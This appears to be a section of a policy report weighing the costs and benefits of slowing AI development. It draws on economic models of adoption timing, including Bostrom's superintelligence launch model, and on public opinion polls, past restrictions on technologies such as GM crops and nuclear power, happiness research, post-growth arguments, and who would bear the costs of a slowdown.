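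If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the possible damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also loses less, since more of the benefit comes later. A more powerful technology is therefore not necessarily more urgent to adopt. But faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

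The model fits misuse and accidents in particular industries better than it fits superintelligence. It concerns when companies adopt a technology, so it cannot cover a catastrophe that begins inside a developer's data center. It also treats years without a catastrophe as evidence of lower risk, which would be a mistake if the worst problems appear only in more capable systems, as Scher and colleagues expect. The model assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, some early adoption would be worth the risk. The mathematics requires growth below the rate at which society discounts the future, 4% in the example, so the model does not apply to an economy growing as fast as Plan A's.

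### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

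Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

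The more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterward and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. With Bostrom's annual death rates of 2.5% before launch and 0.07% after, the best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives longer waits for higher starting risks, such as 9.4 years for 50%. But when research makes very little progress, it is often best to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

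These waits are probably too short even for people who accept Bostrom's ethics. Most people are fairly young, and only about 0.76% of the world's population, or 62 million people, dies each year. The model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is what 40 years of remaining life would imply if the young and the old were equally likely to die. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model implies. The table applies the formula to different views of how much is lost by waiting, always with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

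| What is lost by waiting | Yearly loss | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's assumed death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Lives, at today's actual death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Only humanity's long-term future, at a made-up rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The 11-year figure would be slightly lower in practice, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be about as long as Plan A's slowdown. The last row excludes individual deaths and includes only the chance that nuclear war, a pandemic or something else destroys civilization first. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar balance, in which the risk from AI falls during a delay while other risks build up, and concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries.

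The answer also depends on whether a society can pause and how quickly medicine improves. In a post on *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden extended Jones's model to let a society pause while safety improves. A coding error hid some cases in which pausing was the best choice, until a correction in August 2025. Bostrom finds that better medicine would justify much longer waits. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Medical progress from restricted AI would therefore make a long halt less harmful to people alive today.

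Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, while researchers study the real system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. The argument supports a late slowdown more than an immediate halt, though a company only a few months ahead of its rivals might not have time for even a short pause.

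### Whether future people count

Bostrom had looked at the same choice very differently in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which counted everyone who might ever live. By that count, each year of delay is a far greater loss than the deaths of people alive today, because humanity could have used that year to settle more of the universe. But extinction would be a greater loss still. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of that time, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

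Few people would accept that conclusion. Shulman and Thornley object that this kind of reasoning implies people today should accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on such reasoning and doesn't need to, since the interests of present people already justify doing much more about catastrophes.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution either. With γ at 2, when Jones lowers the model's discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives mean more people alive in every future generation, and the model counts all of them. As with the earlier results, the 91% is relevant only if nobody could get those longer lives more safely by waiting.

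Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its ethical starting point largely determined its conclusion. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the comments that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of life-years leaves out these wishes. Another commenter compared the paper's view to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stood in their way.

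Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete account of ethics. He thinks it could be one part of a better account, and that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is a fair defense of studying the view, but not of basing policy on it alone. A person can care much less about strangers in the distant future than about living people and still think that human extinction would be far worse than everyone dying of old age. Häggström, a critic of the paper, is 58 and has more to gain than most from an early cure for aging, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances.

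### Who bears the risk

These models usually add up everyone's gains and losses, which hides how unevenly they could be distributed. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. Bostrom's 97% limit can also be read as the share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity would be acceptable if the other 3% each lived for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would agree to this, so life expectancy alone can't be the right test.

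Rich and poor people would also choose differently. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, a society with half the average American consumption should run the AI for about 11 years, while one with twice the average shouldn't use it at all. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or unhappy have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. But poor people would gain only if the new wealth and medicine reached them. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper feared a future in which whoever controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else forever. Some people's lives might then be worse than death, an outcome the life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

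The people who choose the pace of AI have different incentives from everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a dangerous technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) finds that a selfish developer who values personal survival should accept more risk than is right for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might then not lower the overall risk, because such a developer could respond by launching sooner. Jones suggests looking at a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would charge companies for some of the danger they create, but no tax could compensate people for extinction. A government that thought the risk too high would still have to limit the technology itself.

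## Whether societies accept slower growth for other goods

A government could lose an election over a limit on AI even if the limit was worth the slower growth. People may tell pollsters they would give up more than they actually would. Votes on real taxes are better evidence of what they would accept, and past restrictions on technology show how long governments have kept such limits in place.

### What people say about slowing AI

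Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so and 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives similar figures for February, 63% and 2%. Neither question mentioned any drawback to slowing down. In another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the United States has a large enough lead to slow down and stay ahead.

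Other pollsters did mention a tradeoff. The table combines a Gallup survey described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), a European study by YouGov, and a Change Research survey from *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

| Who answered | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
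|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, September 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Adults in seven EU countries, autumn 2025 | Effective regulation, even if it slows AI development | Free development, even with less regulation | 55–73% to 11–20%, depending on the country |
| US registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
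| 2,702 US registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Keeping the lead with looser rules | A majority for stricter rules |

These are large majorities, but slower AI development is hardly a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Losing the lead to China is a more serious one, though still distant for most households. None of the four questions involved a sacrifice that people would feel themselves. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected rapid AI progress to make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. A harder question would be whether people would accept an economy 20% smaller than it could have been, or wait ten more years for a cancer drug.

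Answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Yet 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Many people seem to accept the principle behind a halt but choose something milder when they can. The survey used an opt-in online panel, and its description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons but no cost to the public. The results are decent evidence that legal limits on the pace of AI development would be popular, and they suggest that support for a halt would shrink once politicians offered a compromise.

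In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a design that makes it harder for people to agree with everything. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Each regulation aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, and the regulations also varied in who would write the rules and whether they would be national or international. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when its aim was safety. Because both regulations in a pair often had the same aim, this means that safety won about 60% to 40% when the aims differed. This preference is clear but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results held without them.

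The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in those two countries may care more about technology-driven growth. People with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs also favored safety less strongly, so AI policymakers may be more willing to take risks than the public.

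Other evidence from China is consistent with this. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Asterisk. It warns that optimism can be hard to tell apart from fear among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The most direct survey question about slowing down is now old. After the 2023 open letter, a Beijing research center found that 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months on training models beyond GPT-4, and another 5.65% wanted a broader one. In the same period, 51% of American adults supported a pause, the Jamestown Foundation reports. China's government doesn't need to win elections, so it could impose a slowdown even if the public disliked it. State media have at least aired the idea, with a commentary in China Daily's *Superintelligence development*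 (2026) calling it better "to slow down a bit" for the sake of safety.

European support for AI rules does not seem to come from hostility to AI. Social Europe describes a survey in which 35% of people in continental Europe thought AI was already harming society, compared with 50% of Americans. More than 40% in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary were neutral or had no opinion on AI's merits, so European views could still change a lot.

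Opinion looks unsettled even in the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, worry about AI rose with age, from 41% among people aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those over 65. The AP-NORC poll found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differed, but the age pattern would probably not reverse so easily if people held firm views.

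### What people choose when they have to pay

People who say they worry about climate change may still oppose paying to limit it. Large majorities in both Washington State and France told pollsters that they were worried about the climate. Yet Washington's voters, who reliably elect Democrats, rejected proposals to charge for carbon emissions by about 59% to 41% in 2016 and 57% to 43% in 2018. In France, a planned rise in fuel taxes set off the yellow vest protests of 2018, and the government dropped it.

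But Washington's legislature later passed a carbon price, and in 2024 about 62% of voters chose to keep it. People may reject a cost in advance but accept it once they are used to it and can see what the money pays for. A slowdown in AI would have more trouble winning this kind of support, because people couldn't see its main benefit, a catastrophe that didn't happen. Plan A avoids part of this problem by promising cures and rapid growth during the slowdown.

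Competition also changes what people choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online participants raced to develop a technology. In each round they chose between safe and unsafe development, knowing both players' progress and earnings. The researchers varied the maximum risk of a setback from 10% to 90%. Falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe choice. A game between two strangers differs greatly from national politics, but the result is a reason to doubt that voters who would accept a Chinese lead in a survey would be as accepting if China took one.

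### Four technologies that societies held back

Societies have often turned down a technology's benefits to protect something else, and some of these choices have lasted for decades.

| Restriction | What it protected | What it cost | Who paid | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European limits on growing genetically modified (GM) crops | The environment, food safety and consumer choice | Higher yields and lower pesticide use | Farmers and seed companies | Yes, since the late 1990s |
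| Germany's nuclear exit | Safety from accidents and radioactive waste | An estimated €3–8 billion a year | Electricity users and people breathing pollution from coal | Yes, with one brief reversal |
| US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land | Quiet | Faster travel | Airlines, aircraft makers and mostly wealthy passengers | For 52 years |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | The safety and dignity of children | One way to have a genetically related child | A small number of infertile people | Yes, so far |

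European countries grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is in Spain. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review of studies from around the world found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were largest in developing countries, so European farmers probably lost less than these figures suggest. Europe also imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, so its meat industry avoids much of the cost. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to ease the rules for many newer gene-edited crops.

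Germany's exit from nuclear power was more expensive. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the country's reactors in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that the closures after 2011 cost €3–8 billion a year, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and their pollution killed people. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, when 59% of respondents in a national poll thought the closure was wrong. A government can therefore keep a restriction after it loses majority support, especially when reversing it would be slow and expensive.

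The supersonic ban dates from 1973, and President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. By then engineers had shown that an aircraft could break the sound barrier without its boom reaching the ground. The rule limited speed to prevent noise, so it also banned quiet supersonic aircraft and left companies with little reason to develop them. A compute cap carries a similar risk, because it would block large training runs even when they are safe. Regulators could reduce that risk by stating in advance what evidence would let a developer exceed the cap.

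### Whether these cases resemble AI

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses past cases to argue that restraint is normal. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear energy, GM foods, human cloning and much medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought".

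These cases refute the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology, but they are less helpful on whether anyone can hold back AI, which is worth more than most of the technologies involved. Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of power, and most people would never have flown on a supersonic aircraft. In RAND's simulations, the typical gain from AI agents after 20 years is well over half of an economy's output. Losses in the earlier cases were also spread thinly or hard to see. For example, nobody knows which Germans died from the extra coal smoke. With AI, much of the loss would fall on a few companies worth trillions of dollars, and they would know exactly what a limit was costing them.

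Rivalry between states is an even bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. France's reactors give it no power over Germany, which can buy the electricity. A country that limited its own AI could also buy AI services from abroad, which would lower the economic cost of the limits. But those services would not protect it from a rival whose AI gave it military dominance.

Grace's best example on this point is the genetic enhancement of humans, which countries have barely pursued even though it could make them more competitive. She notes that they held back without an explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. However, a country would have to wait at least 20 years for enhanced children to grow up, which gives its rivals plenty of time to respond, whereas an advantage in AI might become decisive within months.

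Grace also argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, it has no economic value and there is no underlying pressure to build it. This argument holds if leaders believe the danger is that great. Whether they believe this also determines whether rival governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and none of the four cases shows how to convince them.

### What richer people want more of

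A wealthier society may be more willing to give up growth for safety. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones, the economist behind several of the models of AI risk, tried to explain why health care grew from about 5% of the American economy in 1950 to about 15% in 2000. Their answer is that a third car adds little to a person's life, while an extra year in which to enjoy the first two adds a lot. In the simplest version of their model, people divide their income between health spending h and other consumption c so that

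h/c = η × the value of a year of life

where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%.

Suppose η is 0.03, a made-up figure. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's AI models, h/c is 0.18 and people should spend about 15% of their income on health. If consumption doubles and γ is 2, a year of life becomes worth 13 years of consumption, and the best share rises to 28%. Hall and Jones's simulations suggested that the best share would probably exceed 30% by mid-century.

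Not all the growth in American health spending reflects such preferences. Other rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on health and their people live longer, so high prices and waste must explain part of the growth. The spending does suggest that rich people will pay a lot for survival, which favors caution about AI. But they mostly pay for their own treatment, and if they expect AI to cure their diseases, the same preference could make them impatient with a slowdown. Delivering good medicine with restricted AI would therefore matter politically as well as morally.

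### Whether more income makes people happier

If extra income stopped improving people's lives at some point, rich countries would lose almost nothing by giving up growth. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people care about how their income compares with their neighbors', and growth can't raise everyone's income relative to everyone else's. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later disputed the pattern, finding that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives. They found no income level at which satisfaction stopped rising.

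Psychologists have had a similar dispute about individuals. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, though their overall rating of their lives kept improving. Killingsworth then collected reports from people's phones throughout the day and found no such ceiling. In 2023, he, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalyzed the data and found that happiness leveled off at around $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth of people but kept rising with income for everyone else.

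In these studies, happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an economy that is 25% larger would add only about a third as much happiness as a doubling would. Slower growth in a rich country would still mean some lost happiness, but much less than the loss in dollars suggests. The studies mostly compare people with different incomes at one time, so they can't show how happy a whole society would become if everyone got richer together. Nobody has data on incomes as high as those predicted in Plan A.

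### The post-growth case

Post-growth economists think wealthy countries should stop treating growth as a goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They argue that companies competing for profit will neglect safety, and that an AI developed to serve endless growth might come to treat people as resources. They would replace maximizing with satisficing, which means meeting several basic needs at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Under this approach, a government might use AI to get everyone adequate health care, housing and energy while keeping pollution and resource use within fixed limits.

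Their proposals overlap with several constrained pathways:

- Caps on resource use, such as limits on data centers' energy or a "compute budget". Caps would prevent rebound, in which cheaper and more efficient AI leads people to use so much more of it that total energy use rises.
- Tool AI in preference to agents, because people keep control of a tool.
- Nonprofit or public ownership of the main AI labs, perhaps through an international institution modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.
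- A job guarantee, shorter working hours or a basic income for people whose work AI replaces.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared 417 occupations to see whose work AI threatens. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be unsatisfying. That pattern had weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, with teachers, therapists and senior executives among those exposed. If this is right, fast AI progress would take away work that people value, and a higher income would not fully make up for it. However, the estimates measure which tasks AI could affect, not which jobs will disappear.

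The argument about competition is the most convincing part of their case. The idea that AI built in a growth economy would learn to pursue growth is weaker, because developers don't train models to raise GDP. Ending the profit motive would not end the race. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and a post-growth country with a hostile neighbor would have the same reason to want powerful AI. A cap on energy would be a blunt safety measure, since it would restrict harmless services along with dangerous training runs and still allow more capable models as algorithms improved.

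O'Neill and colleagues rely partly on the claim that income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. Happiness research supports a weaker claim, that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

### Whether stagnation makes politics worse

The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth also makes societies more tolerant and democratic. People judge how well they live by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people are doing better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and are more willing to share. When incomes stagnate, they can feel better off only by getting ahead of somebody else. Friedman finds this pattern in much of American and European history, though he acknowledges the Great Depression in the United States as an important exception, since it led to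 the New Deal.

The arithmetic of redistribution supports Friedman's view. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20% of all income. If the economy grows by 2% and all the growth goes to that half, its income rises by 10% and nobody else loses income. Without growth, any gain for the poor has to come out of someone else's income, and that person will probably fight it. Post-growth policies depend heavily on redistribution, so they would require a great deal of generosity, which Friedman thinks people are least likely to show when the economy isn't growing.

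Scott Alexander makes a broader version of the argument at Astral Codex Ten. He thinks blocking technology a little causes poverty and preventable deaths, and blocking it too much traps whole civilizations in pessimism and "zero-sum thinking". He supports Plan A anyway because of the boom it predicts.

Slowing AI might not harm politics the way ending growth would. On Friedman's account, people compare their lives with their past, so people in a country that grew by 2% a year would still feel they were making progress, even if AI agents could have brought 5%. That would change if a neighboring country allowed the agents and visibly pulled ahead, which is another reason limits would be easier to sustain if rivals shared them. A halt that crashed the stock market would also feel like a loss, because people would remember what their savings used to be worth.

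### Who would bear the cost

Compensation could make a slowdown easier to accept, but the amount available depends on how much growth remains. In Plan A, every American receives a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A halt would produce no such dividend. It would protect workers whose jobs AI threatened, but hurt investors and people with diseases that better AI might have cured.

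Slower growth would be hardest on poor countries. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 a year does roughly 60 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $85,000. Post-growth economists accept this and criticize growth only in wealthy nations. But limits on frontier AI would affect everyone who might have used it, including people in poor countries. Europe's caution about GM crops affected Africa, where some governments avoided the crops partly for fear of losing European customers.

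How much poor countries would lose from a slowdown depends on what holds them back. Many could gain a lot from existing models, which every pathway would leave in use, and from ordinary investment in roads, schools and electricity. They would lose more if AI agents could do the work of the doctors and engineers they lack. Plan A includes data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth for other countries, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would have little say in a slowdown, though they already have little say in the current race, which could kill their citizens too.
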